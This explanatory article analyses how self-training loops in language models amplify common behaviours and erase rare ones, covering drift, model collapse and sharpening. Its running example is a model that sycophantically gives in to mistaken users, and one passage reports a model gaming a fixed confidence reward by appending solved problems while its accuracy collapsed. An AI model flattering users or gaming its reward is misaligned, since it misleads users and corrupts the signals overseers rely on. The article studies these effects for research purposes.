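# How repeated training on a model's own outputs strengthens common behaviours and removes rare ones

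## Self-training loops: what is copied, what is selected and what carries over

In a self-training loop, a language model's outputs repeatedly become training data for its next version. Developers build such loops because human-written examples are expensive and grow scarcer as tasks get harder. The loop also puts the model's existing habits into its training data. If a model agrees with mistaken users slightly more often than it corrects them, its next training data will contain slightly more agreement than correction. Whether that tendency then grows, fades or stays the same depends on how the loop works, because "training a model on its own outputs" covers several procedures with quite different effects.

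### A model as a set of probabilities

A language model is a conditional probability distribution. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible response y. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) starts from the same definition. A response is a string of tokens (words or pieces of words), and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. Sampling means drawing a response at random according to these probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different responses.

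When a user states a mistaken opinion and asks for the model's view, the model might agree with probability 0.55 and disagree with probability 0.45. Each behaviour covers thousands of differently worded responses. The 0.55 is the sum of the probabilities of all the responses that agree, and each of those responses may have a far lower probability.

Temperature, T, is a setting that raises each probability to the power 1/T before sampling and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature below 1 concentrates probability on what was already likely, and a temperature above 1 spreads it out. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) describes an equivalent procedure for T = 1/n, which draws n samples and accepts the result only if all n are identical. If the example had only two possible responses, two draws would agree on giving in with probability 0.3025 and on holding firm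 with probability 0.2025, so at T = 1/2 the model would give in about 60% of the time. In practice, temperature acts on each token in turn, so this figure is exact only where a single token decides between the two behaviours. Many systems also exclude unlikely tokens. Top-p sampling, for example, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p and discards the rest, so a behaviour that can only begin with a discarded token never appears in the sample.

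### How training changes the probabilities

Post-training is the further training that developers give a model after it has learned to predict text. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides it into supervised fine-tuning, preference fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check.

Supervised fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a set of example responses, adjusting its internal parameters (weights) to raise the probability of each token in those responses. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the model's probabilities approach the frequencies in the data. If 70% of the examples show a model holding firm, the trained model should end up holding firm about 70% of the time.

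Preference training uses pairs of responses in which a person or a program has marked one as better. The common method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived as a simpler route to the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback. It minimizes

−log σ( β [ log π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x) − log π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x) ] ),

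where y_w is the preferred response, y_l the rejected one, π_ref a reference model, β a positive constant and σ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Training raises the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with the largest adjustments on pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round. Fine-tuning aims at a frequency. A preference pair supplies only a direction, and how far the model moves in that direction depends on β, on the data and on how long training lasts.

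In reinforcement learning the model generates responses, a reward function assigns each a number r, and training raises the average reward. Developers usually subtract a KL penalty, β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new model and a reference model. That divergence is the average, over responses from the new model, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, and it is zero only when the two models agree. The best possible solution has a closed form, which Rafailov and colleagues also use: the new probability of a response is proportional to

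π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ).

When β is small, a small difference in reward can change behaviour a lot. Suppose giving in earns 0.1 more reward than holding firm and β is 0.1. The ratio of their probabilities is then multiplied by e, about 2.72, so the probability of giving in rises from 0.55 to 0.77.

Distillation trains one model, the student, to match another, the teacher, either by imitating the teacher's text or by matching its probabilities for each next token. In self-distillation, the teacher is the model itself, an earlier version of it, or the same model with extra context. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, review a popular recent form, which *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) applies to mathematical reasoning. The student writes an answer, and the teacher only gives its probabilities for the next token at each position in that answer. The teacher has the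 same weights as the student but also has the reference solution in its prompt. Training shrinks the gap between the teacher's probabilities and the student's. Robert and Qader put the literature on this method at more than two hundred works by August 2026.

### Log-odds, entropy and pass@k

Amplification is easier to measure in log-odds than in probabilities, which bunch up near 0 and 1. The log-odds of one behaviour against another is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. For the running example it is log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. An even split has log-odds of 0, and a probability of 0.99 corresponds to 4.6. On this scale the step from 0.99 to 0.999 is as large as the step from 0.5 to 0.91. The KL-penalized solution adds the reward difference divided by β to the original log-odds, which is how 0.20 became 1.20 in the calculation above.

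Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is the average of −log p over the outcomes, where p is each outcome's probability, and it is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A split of 0.55 to 0.45 has an entropy of 0.99 bits, close to the 1 bit of a fair coin, while a split of 0.95 to 0.05 has 0.29 bits. A model that always did the same thing would have an entropy of zero.

Researchers who train models on mathematics or code also report pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If one model solves each of two problems half the time, and another always solves the first but never the second, both have a pass@1 of 50%. The first model's pass@5 is about 97%, while the second's is still 50%. Robert and Qader recommend tracking pass@k because an average score can hide a loss of variety.

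### One round of a loop

In each round, the current model samples responses to a set of prompts. Some rule then keeps, discards, ranks or scores them. Training on the result produces an updated model, which generates the responses for the next round. In reinforcement learning a round may be a single update on a small batch of prompts, whereas in other methods it is a complete training run.

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the Self-Taught Reasoner, an early self-training loop for language models. The researchers prompted GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, to write out its reasoning and an answer for each of 9,741 multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. They kept the reasoning that led to correct answers. Where the model failed, they gave it the correct answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that led there, and stored the result as if there had been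 no hint. They then fine-tuned the model on the stored reasoning and repeated the process until performance stopped improving. The final model answered 72.5% of test questions correctly, against 73.0% for a model thirty times larger that others had fine-tuned to answer without writing out its reasoning. The method was inspired by expert iteration, an older reinforcement learning technique in which a fast "apprentice" learns to imitate a slower "expert" and the improved apprentice then takes the expert's place.

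### Which outputs the loop keeps

The simplest rule for choosing training data is to keep every output. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) sampled one solution for each of about 10,000 programming problems, removed only empty responses and one-line stubs, and fine-tuned the model on the rest without checking whether the code worked. After a single round, one of their models, Qwen3-30B-Instruct, rose from 42.4% to 55.3% at pass@1 and from 53.5% to 71.6% at pass@5 on a coding benchmark. They had changed the sampling temperature and truncated unlikely tokens, so the training data already differed from the model's ordinary output, and they attribute the gains to that difference. A loop copies without selecting only if it samples at a temperature of 1 with no truncation.

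A loop can instead favour the responses with the highest probability or confidence under the model. Huang and colleagues call any score computed from the model alone a self-reward, and their simplest example is the log-probability of the whole response. Their fine-tuning method, a form of best-of-n, draws n responses to each prompt and trains on the one with the highest self-reward. They call the general effect sharpening, a shift of probability towards responses the model already scores highly. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) uses a different self-reward, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from uniform, averaged over the response.

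Majority voting compares only final answers. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, sample 64 responses to a mathematics problem, treat the most common final answer as correct, and reward responses that match it with 1 and the others with 0. This raised one seven-billion-parameter model's score from 12.9% to 40.2% on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, without training on an answer key. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, combine this method with DPO and distinguish two sources of error. The model's most probable answer may be wrong, in which case more samples will not help, or the vote may be wrong because the sample was small.

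The last common rule is to let a judge choose which outputs to train on. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter model write four candidate responses to each prompt and then score them out of five. The best and worst candidates became a preference pair for DPO. Over three versions, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.9% to 15.4% to 20.4%. The judge can also be a mechanical test. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) reports a loop for code that admits only programs that pass a strict launch test, and it makes the general point that the filter defines the next round's training data. If a filter favours agreeable answers, the next model will learn from agreeable answers.

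Self-distillation with extra context does not fit neatly under any of these rules. It can use every response the student writes, but the training target comes from a copy of the model that sees the extra context, and any effect of that context on the copy can pass into the student.

### What the next round starts from

A restarted loop trains the same original model afresh in every round, so only the data carry over. Zelikman and colleagues used this method to avoid overfitting. A continued loop starts each round from the previous round's weights, as when Yuan and colleagues trained their third model from their second. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) ran preference training both ways. Traits that grew reliably in the continued loop mostly did not grow in the restarted one.

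One plausible reason for such a gap is that a restarted loop returns to the original model's habits at the start of each round and carries changes forward only through a finite set of examples, while a continued loop can add each small change to the earlier ones. The reference model in the KL penalty also matters. If the reward function and the reference both stay fixed, the formula above gives the same best solution in every round, and extra rounds only bring the model closer to it. If each round uses the latest model as the reference, the penalty limits how far the model moves in that round but not how far it moves in total.

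### Whether the score keeps up with the model

Scores can come from a fixed source, such as an answer key, or be recomputed each round from the updated model. Zhao and colleagues tried both approaches with their confidence score. When the original model supplied the scores, the model in training learned, at around the hundredth update, to append an already solved problem to its answers, which raised its score while its accuracy collapsed. Training remained stable when the current model supplied the scores, though that stability may not last. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of confidence and voting rewards, and performance rose and later fell with all of them, except when the training set was small.

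Recomputing the score also changes how a lean develops. If the reference moves with the model, a fixed score adds the same amount to the log-odds every round, whereas a score based on the model's current probabilities adds more as the lean grows. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a loop of this second type, in which the reward is the current model's log-probability and the current model is also the reference. Teachers can also be fixed or updated. The teacher in *Self-Distilled Reasoner* stays frozen at the initial model, while *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) studies loops in which each updated student becomes the next teacher.

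| Loop | What training favours | Start of each round | Score or teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zelikman and colleagues | Reasoning that reaches the known answer | Original model | Fixed answer key |
| Yuan and colleagues | Responses the model rates highest | Previous round's model | Recomputed |
| Zuo and colleagues | Responses with the majority answer | Previous round's model | Recomputed |
| Zhao and colleagues | Responses with the highest confidence | Previous round's model | Recomputed (fixed in a comparison run) |
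| Roe and colleagues, fine-tuning | All responses equally | Original model | None |
| Roe and colleagues, DPO | Latest model's responses over the original model's | Previous round's model (original in a comparison run) | None |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues | Whatever the copy with extra context finds likely | Previous round's model | Teacher renewed |

### The question for a model at 0.55

The first round is easy to predict under some of these rules. If the loop keeps every response and samples at a temperature of 1, about 55% of the new examples will show the model giving in, and only chance or the learner's own tendencies can change that figure. If the loop kept only the more common behaviour, every example would show the model giving in. A judge that scored correction above agreement would instead increase the share of examples in which the model holds firm, even though that behaviour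 started out less common.

Real loops lie between these cases and run for many rounds. After ten or a hundred rounds, the probability of giving in may be close to 1, close to 0 or still near 0.55. The outcome is also uncertain for behaviours that begin far below 0.45. A response that appears once in a thousand samples may be missing from a round's training data, which leaves the next model no example of it to learn from.

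## Copying without selection: averages hold while rare behaviours disappear

The simplest loop keeps every response, samples at a temperature of 1 and trains a model that reproduces the frequencies in its data exactly. If the model that gives in with probability 0.55 answers the prompt 100 times and gives in 58 times, the next model gives in with probability 0.58. Population geneticists use the same procedure, called the Wright–Fisher process, to describe how gene variants spread or vanish by chance when each generation is a finite sample of the one before. They call this random change drift. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) shows that the match is exact for a simple text generator that draws words independently at their observed frequencies.

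### One round of copying

Let p be the current probability of giving in and n the number of sampled responses. The number that give in has a binomial distribution with mean np, so the expected frequency in the next round is p. A probability of 0.55 therefore does not tend to grow or shrink, though chance still moves it. The standard deviation of the new frequency is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 0.05 for p = 0.55 and n = 100. At that sample size, holding firm becomes the more common behaviour after one round about 13% of the time. With 10,000 responses, the standard deviation is 0.005 and such a reversal is practically impossible.

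Variety behaves differently. A convenient measure of it is 2p(1 − p), the probability that two independent responses show different behaviours. If p′ is the frequency in the next round, the expected value of p′² is p² + p(1 − p)/n, because sampling adds its variance to the square of the mean. The expected variety is therefore

2p(1 − p) · (1 − 1/n),

and every further round multiplies it by 1 − 1/n again. The model at 0.55 starts with a variety of 0.495. With 100 responses per round, the expected figure halves in 69 rounds. With 10,000 it takes about 6,900. The same factor applies to any number of competing behaviours, and Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, confirmed it in simulation to within 0.5%.

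The average can hold while variety shrinks because separate runs of the loop drift toward different rates. If many developers started from the same model and each ran ten rounds of 100 responses, their models would still give in 55% of the time on average, but the standard deviation between the models would have grown to about 0.15.

### Where copying ends

If every response in some round gives in, the next model always gives in and never produces an example of holding firm again. Likewise, if every response holds firm, giving in disappears. Each round has some chance of producing one of these outcomes, so every run ends in uniform behaviour if it continues long enough. The expected probability of giving in stays at 0.55 throughout, and its final value can only be 0 or 1, so the probability of ending at 1 must be 0.55. Giving in therefore takes over in 55% of runs, and holding firm, initially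 the less common behaviour, takes over in the other 45%.

A single run that ends in near-certain sycophancy therefore does not prove that the loop strengthens sycophancy. Repeating the run from the same starting model would help to show whether it does. Drift would move almost half of the runs away from sycophancy, whereas a loop that amplified the model's initial lean would move most of them towards it.

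Drift is also slow when samples are large. With n responses per round, behaviour becomes uniform after an average of roughly 2nH rounds, where H is the entropy of the starting split, measured with natural logarithms. For a split of 0.55 to 0.45, that is about 138 rounds with 100 responses per round and about 13,800 with 10,000. The language-model experiments described below ran for between three and thirteen rounds.

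### Why rare behaviours go first

A behaviour with probability p is missing from n responses with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A behaviour that appears in 1% of responses therefore has a 37% chance of being missing from a sample of 100. If it is missing, a model that copies the sample exactly would never show it again. The behaviour's average frequency across all cases is still 1%, because in the other 63% of cases it appears in 1.6% of responses on average. If a model had 100 different behaviours at 1% each, it would lose about 37 of them in the first round.

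The chance that a behaviour is missing from a sample depends on its expected number of copies, np, where n is the number of responses and p is the behaviour's probability. A behaviour expected to appear once is missing 37% of the time, and one expected to appear three times is missing about 5% of the time. A behaviour with a probability of one in a thousand has a 90% chance of being absent from 100 responses, but less than one chance in 20,000 of being absent from 10,000. The option with probability 0.45 has effectively no chance of disappearing from a sample of 100.

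An average score would not show this loss. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving each of many hard problems on any attempt. After one round of exact copying with 100 attempts per problem, its expected pass@1 is still 1%, but it can no longer solve about 37% of the problems.

### Where the idealisation fails

The calculation treats each prompt's probabilities as separate, but a neural network uses the same weights for all prompts, so training on an example from one prompt also changes its behaviour on others. An exact copier trained on one solution per programming problem, as in the experiment by Zhang, Bai and colleagues, would have kept repeating that solution, yet their model's pass@5 went up. If a general habit of deferring to users produces the lean on thousands of prompts, the relevant n is probably closer to the total number of examples than to the number for one prompt. A behaviour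 that appears only on a handful of unusual prompts has far fewer examples supporting it.

Training also adjusts the weights in small steps instead of setting frequencies directly. The step that raises a response's log-probability, log π(y), averages exactly zero over the model's own responses, because the probabilities of all responses must add up to one. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, analyse a loop that takes one step on each fresh sample. On average the weights do not move, and the expected probabilities stay constant apart from an error proportional to the square of the step size. Individual steps still move the weights randomly. They prove that this random movement lowers entropy on average if entropy is concave along the possible updates, which means that a step in one direction loses more entropy than an equal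 step in the opposite direction gains.

They also ran the loop in reverse, lowering the probability of every sampled response. The theorem predicts that average entropy will still fall, even though this most often lowers the probability of common responses and so might be expected to raise entropy. The predicted fall comes through infrequent but large drops, and they observed such drops. This supports their view that the noise itself reduces variety, whether training raises or lowers the probability of the sampled responses.

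Imperfect fitting can either slow or speed the loss of variety. Gilestro put small networks through the same loop. Two networks that generated sequences lost variety more slowly than exact drift, because they gave some probability to items missing from their training data. An image generator lost variety faster than exact drift, because it concentrated on its most common outputs. It began with thirty kinds of handwritten digit and produced only one after fifteen rounds. Gilestro reproduced each result by adding one adjustment to the drift model, either a small chance of switching to another item or a change of temperature.

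Linguists also have to separate chance from preference when they study how languages change. *Neutral Evolution* (Blythe, 2011) proposes random copying as the baseline. Under copying alone, only one variant eventually survives, but occasional switches between variants can keep several in use indefinitely. Blythe treats a nonlinear relationship between how often a variant has occurred and its chance of being used as a form of selection. By that standard, Gilestro's image generator selects for its common outputs even though nobody filtered its data, and so does any loop that samples at a low temperature.

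Riis describes a subtler loss in text generators that choose each word based on the few words before it. When a rare phrase drops out of the sample, the generator falls back on a shorter context. The phrase that made the prose distinctive may disappear even if every word remains, so the text stays fluent but becomes more generic.

For a common behaviour in a large training set, a small copying error in a consistent direction soon outweighs drift. If imperfect fitting raised the probability of giving in by 0.01 each round, forty rounds would take the model from 0.55 to 0.95. With 10,000 responses per round, drift over those forty rounds would have a standard deviation of only about 0.03.

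### When a copying error stays bounded

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, worked out a condition under which such errors cannot build up without limit. Their loop retrains on a growing dataset. In each round people contribute m new examples, and the current model labels or completes another k. The researchers track a bias statistic φ, such as the share of outputs that are toxic. They call a training procedure consistently calibrated if the average value of φ in the model's outputs stays within δ of its value in the training data, whatever labels those data contain. If this holds, and if the error does not grow with the size of the dataset, the gap between the model and the original human data never exceeds

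δ · (m + k)/m,

however many rounds the loop runs.

To derive the formula, suppose the model's outputs exceed the human level of φ by an amount a. In the long run a share k/(m + k) of the training data comes from models, so the training data as a whole exceed the human level by ak/(m + k). The next model adds at most δ. Growth stops when a = ak/(m + k) + δ, which gives a = δ(m + k)/m. If models supply 80% of the new data, the limit is 5δ. With no human data, as in a pure self-training loop, m is zero and the formula gives no limit.

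In Gilestro's drift model, how much variety survives depends on the number of new human examples added each round. Ten per round are enough to preserve about 95% of the original variety, even in a very large training set. A rare behaviour is much harder to protect. If it occurs once in 10,000 human examples, even 10,000 new ones per round have only a 63% chance of including it.

Calibration depends heavily on how the model produces its outputs. Taori and Hashimoto give the example of photographs that don't show whether a woman is a doctor or a nurse, in a dataset that labels two thirds of these women as nurses. A classifier that always chooses the most probable label labels them all as nurses, which makes the next dataset more skewed. A model that samples its labels keeps the share at two thirds.

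A similar skew grew in their experiment with a real image-labelling system. In the image categories they tracked, about 70% of the people in the original data had the label "female". The first model already applied that label 90% of the time. After 16 rounds in which models supplied 80% of the new labels, the figure was 97%.

For text, the researchers used GPT-2 small, an early language model, and restarted from its original weights in each of 13 rounds. Models again supplied 80% of the new examples. They compared top-p sampling, with p at 0.9, with beam search, which extends several candidate continuations and keeps those with the highest overall probability. They counted quotation marks as a rough sign of repetitive text. The average per completion rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search. The second increase exceeded the limit they had calculated, but they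 had estimated δ from the first model alone, which can underestimate it.

Beam search also made toxic continuations rarer, moving the outputs further from the original human data. In that data 23% of continuations were toxic, compared with 14.5% of the first model's outputs. After 13 rounds the rate was still 14.5% with sampling but had fallen to 11.5% with beam search.

The researchers then tried to stabilise beam search by making the model memorise its training examples, which earlier work on image classifiers had linked to sampler-like behaviour. Training for five times as long reduced the final number of quotation marks from 5.7 to 0.8. But perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, rose from 32 to 599 on text outside the training set.

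### Model collapse

The best-known account of what recursive training destroys is by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They use "model collapse" for a two-stage process. A model first loses the rare outputs in the tails of its distribution, then converges on a distribution that looks little like the original and often has much less variety. They identify three sources of error: finite samples, models that cannot represent the data exactly, and training procedures that do not find the best fit. When finite sampling is the only source of error, they reach the result derived above, that each outcome's chance of taking over equals its starting share. They also prove that if each round fits a bell curve to a finite sample from the previous one, the curve's variance eventually shrinks to zero.

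Their language-model experiment fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. Each later generation was trained on its predecessor's continuations of passages from the same text. The models got worse at predicting the real text and began to produce sequences that the first model would almost never have written. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation wrote about jackrabbits with tails of various colours. When a random 10% of the original data was kept in each round, performance degraded only slightly. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) shows that letting data accumulate across rounds can prevent collapse in well-behaved models, but not in all models.

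The experiment is weaker evidence about plain copying than its fame suggests, because the researchers generated the text with beam search. Each round therefore favoured high-probability continuations, in addition to losing rare ones by chance. Taori and Hashimoto's comparison makes it likely that beam search caused some of the degradation.

### Which features of language disappear

Later experiments have examined what changes inside the text. Liu (2026), in *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language*, followed five models with between 124 million and 2.8 billion parameters over eleven generations, counting the original model as the first. In each round the current model wrote 3,000 texts of 256 tokens and then trained on them for one pass, starting from its latest weights. Liu tracked seventeen features of English and graded them by structural depth, the number of nested grammatical relations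 that a feature needs. A word such as "however" needs none and has depth 0, while questions and passives have depth 2. These are the results for GPT-2:

| Structural depth | Change in selected features, first to last generation | Group average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | "However" and similar words +126%, hedges +44%, dashes +29%, exclamation marks −99% | +25% |
| 1 | Regular past tense +80%, colons −65% | −10% |
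| 2 | Question marks −92%, parentheses −57%, passives −56% | −47% |
| 3 | Subjunctives −53% | −53% |

Common measures of complexity rose over the same period. Words grew longer, vocabulary became more varied, and the average sentence's grammatical tree grew deeper, mainly because the model chained more phrases together. A developer who tracked only those measures would have concluded that the language was becoming richer.

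The ranking by depth is a tendency with many exceptions. In one of the larger models, for example, parentheses increased by 723%. The correlation between depth and rate of decline was 0.37 for GPT-2 alone, which was not statistically significant, and 0.54 across all five models. A feature's original frequency had a weaker correlation with its rate of decline across the five models, at 0.23. When GPT-2 trained on fresh human text in each round, there was almost no relation with depth (0.04), which supports the claim that self-generated text causes the pattern.

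Liu's main runs used a temperature of 0.9, removed unlikely tokens and penalised repetition, so they did not copy the model's own distribution. In a shorter test of five generations with plain sampling, the features at depths 0 and 1 each fell by about 11%, while those at depth 2 fell by 26.5%. The growth in words like "however" therefore seems to depend on the altered sampling, but the loss of questions and passives does not seem to.

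Drift is also too weak to explain that loss. GPT-2's sampled text contained about 5.6 passives per thousand tokens, or roughly 4,300 in each round's training data. By the formula above, chance would change that count by about 1.5% in one round and by 3% to 4% over five, perhaps somewhat more because passives cluster within texts. A fall of around a quarter points to a consistent fitting error. Drift is likely to eliminate only features with a handful of copies, and most of the seventeen had hundreds or thousands, so the weak relation with frequency that Liu cites is limited evidence against the idea that rare features disappear first.

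Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested larger models in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, taking their predictions from iterated learning, the study of how languages change as they pass from learner to learner. They ran ten generations of a restarted loop on LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, with 50,000 passages per round, and report that rarer variants disappeared before common ones. They too sampled below a temperature of 1 and removed unlikely tokens, which directly disfavours rare variants, so their result is consistent with drift but does not separate its effect from that of selection.

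### Copying at a larger scale

Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) asked in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* whether collapse was mainly a problem of small models. They used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2, whose original training corpus is public. In each of three rounds, the model generated a billion tokens and was then trained further on them. It generated the texts either without a prompt or from a prompt of 3 or 64 tokens taken from the original corpus.

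The smaller model's average score on six benchmarks fell from 59.9 to between 58.4 and 59.0, depending on the prompts, and the larger model's fell from 65.3 to between 63.1 and 63.6. Perplexity on the original corpus rose from 11.0 to about 12 for the smaller model and from 9.6 to just over 10 for the larger one. Further training alone did not cause the decline, since one round on a billion tokens of real text from OLMo-2's second training stage raised the smaller model's score to 60.6 and left the larger model's at 65.3.

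These declines are slow, as one would expect when a billion tokens leave little room for drift in anything common. In the run without prompts, the smaller model lost most on Natural Questions, a test of factual recall, falling from 29.0 to 26.0. This could reflect a loss of rarely stated facts, but the larger model lost more on reading comprehension. The researchers also measured how similar the generated texts were to one another and found no consistent relation with the benchmark scores. However, average similarity is a coarse measure that would hardly change if a few rare behaviours disappeared.

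Nakamura and colleagues conclude that successful self-training depends on outside knowledge that people build into the procedure. The coding gains that Zhang, Bai and colleagues obtained by changing only the sampling settings are a partial counterexample. Nakamura and colleagues also tested filtering the smaller model's outputs by the model's own perplexity. They generated three times as much text as they needed and trained on the third with the lowest, middle or highest perplexity. After one round, the average scores were 59.8, 59.9 and 59.5 respectively, compared with 59.5 for unfiltered text and 59.9 for the original model.

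## Sharpening towards the model's own most likely response

Plain copying leaves the expected probability of giving in at 0.55. Selection by likelihood moves it in a consistent direction, because the loop trains on the responses that are already most probable under the model. Huang and colleagues presented the standard theory of this process, called sharpening, at ICLR in 2025. Their theorems cover one round of training, scored against one fixed base model, so the behaviour of a longer loop has to be inferred from them.

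### The hidden-knowledge argument

The data-processing inequality, a result in information theory, implies that a procedure that only processes a model's outputs cannot add information the model lacked. Yet several groups had reported that models improved after training on their own answers without outside feedback. Huang and colleagues explain the improvement as computational. In their account, the model already gives the better answer a high probability, but ordinary sampling rarely produces it.

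A model can easily compute the probability of a finished response, but the number of possible responses grows exponentially with length, so nobody can check them all. They prove that finding the most likely response is NP-hard in the worst case. The proof builds simple models whose most likely response encodes the answer to a known hard problem: splitting a network's nodes into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups.

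Greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at every step, can miss the most likely response. Suppose a response starts with token A with probability 0.6 and with token B with probability 0.4, and that three equally likely endings can follow A and only one can follow B. Greedy decoding starts with A and produces a response whose probability is 0.2, although the response that starts with B has probability 0.4.

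Training on the results of a search can teach a model to produce in one attempt a response it would previously have reached only after many. That response may not be a good one. Huang and colleagues use the term "sharpening mechanism" for the hypothesis that the responses with the highest self-reward also perform best on the task. Their theorems do not depend on this hypothesis, because they concern only how a model can learn to produce its most likely response.

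### What counts as a sharpened model

Let y*(x) be the most likely response to prompt x under the base model, or the set of such responses if several tie. A new model π̂ is (ε, δ)-sharpened if

P[ π̂(y*(x) | x) ≥ 1 − δ ] ≥ 1 − ε,

where the outer probability is over prompts. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, for example, the new model must give the base model's top response a probability of at least 0.9 on at least 95% of prompts.

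A value of δ just below one half is often small enough. If a single response has more than half the probability, each of its tokens has a conditional probability above one half, so greedy decoding will find it.

### Two ways to sharpen

When log-probability is the self-reward, best-of-n fine-tuning trains on the most likely of the n responses. If the running example had only two possible responses, one for each behaviour, best-of-2 would keep the response that holds firm only when both draws hold firm, which has probability 0.45², or about 0.20. The rate of giving in would therefore rise to about 80%.

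The alternative is reinforcement learning with the base model's log-probability as the reward and a KL penalty of strength β. Putting this reward into the closed-form solution given earlier yields

π_base(y | x) · exp( log π_base(y | x)/β ) = π_base(y | x)^(1 + 1/β),

rescaled to add up to one. With β = 1, training squares every probability. As β approaches zero, all the probability moves to the top response. Raising probabilities to a power α raises the ratio between any two of them to the same power, so it multiplies their log-odds by α. For β = 1 the log-odds of giving in double from 0.20 to 0.40, and its probability rises to 60%.

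Researchers call the result the power distribution. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) shows that it connects three seemingly unrelated methods. It is the optimum of the reinforcement learning problem above, the target of "power sampling", which draws sharpened responses from a model without training it, and the teacher in a form of self-distillation that trains a model on those samples.

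### Coverage: how many samples sharpening needs

No method based on sampling can select a response that never appears in the sample. Huang and colleagues measure this obstacle with a coverage coefficient,

C_cov = E[ 1/π_base(y*(x) | x) ],

the average over prompts of one divided by the top response's probability. This is also the average number of draws needed to see that response once. If its probability is 0.55, the figure is 1.8. But if it has 100 tokens, each with a conditional probability of 0.9, its probability is about 0.00003 and the figure is about 38,000.

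Their lower bound applies to any algorithm that learns about the base model only by sampling responses and reading off their probabilities. Suppose the algorithm must give the top response more than half the probability on all but a share ε of prompts. In the worst case it needs a total number of samples of at least the order of

C · log|Π| / ( ε² · (1 + log(C/ε)) ),

where C is a limit on the coverage coefficient and |Π| is the number of different models that training could produce, so its logarithm measures how flexible the model is.

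Best-of-n fine-tuning nearly achieves this. With probability at least 1 − ρ, it produces an (ε, δ)-sharpened model from a number of samples of the order of

C_cov · log(|Π|/ρ) · log(1/δ) / (δ ε²),

which matches the lower bound except for logarithmic factors and the dependence on δ. One factor of 1/ε comes from the number of prompts that training needs. The other comes from the number of responses per prompt. Since C_cov is an average, at most a share ε of prompts can have a top response with a probability below ε/C_cov, so drawing somewhat more than C_cov/ε responses per prompt is enough for the rest. A variant that stops sampling once it has seen a sufficiently probable response saves one factor of 1/ε, because it spends few draws on prompts where the model is already confident.

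The guarantee also assumes that the model can represent the sharpened distribution. Huang and colleagues give an example where it cannot. In a small family of models that produce two-token responses, no model assigns the base model's top response a probability above one half, however large its weights.

They argue that coverage is good in practice because 50 samples contained at least one correct answer for between 82% and 100% of questions, depending on the model and task. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the theorem requires coverage of one exact response, not of every response that reaches the right answer. Some of the tasks also had so few possible answers that 50 guesses would nearly always include the right one. However, they also prove more general versions of the theorem, which accept any response almost as likely as the top one and so require less coverage.

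### Why near-ties slow reinforcement learning

The guarantee for reinforcement learning needs an extra assumption, the margin condition. The most likely response must be at least 1 + γ times as probable as any other response, for some positive γ. In the two-response example, 0.55/0.45 is about 1.22, so γ is about 0.22.

If the split were 0.501 to 0.499 instead, the two log-probabilities would differ by only 0.004, and a model that chose evenly between the responses would earn an average reward just 0.002 below the maximum. Training would have to optimise the reward extremely precisely to separate the two. To give the top response a probability of 0.99, the KL penalty β would have to be about 0.0009, compared with about 0.05 for the split of 0.55 to 0.45. The number of samples the guarantee requires grows with 1/γ², so it is about 3,000 times larger for the closer split, though Huang and colleagues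 are not sure that the number actually needed grows this fast.

Best-of-n does not have this problem because it uses only the order of the scores. When the sample contains both responses, it keeps the more likely one, however small the difference. In the near-tie, best-of-2 would therefore raise the probability of the more likely response from 50.1% to 75% in one round.

A reinforcement learning algorithm that deliberately explores unfamiliar responses can work without good coverage if the family of models has enough structure. For one simple family, Huang and colleagues prove that the number of samples this algorithm needs grows only polynomially with the number of features describing a response, while best-of-n fine-tuning can need exponentially many.

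### Gains over greedy decoding

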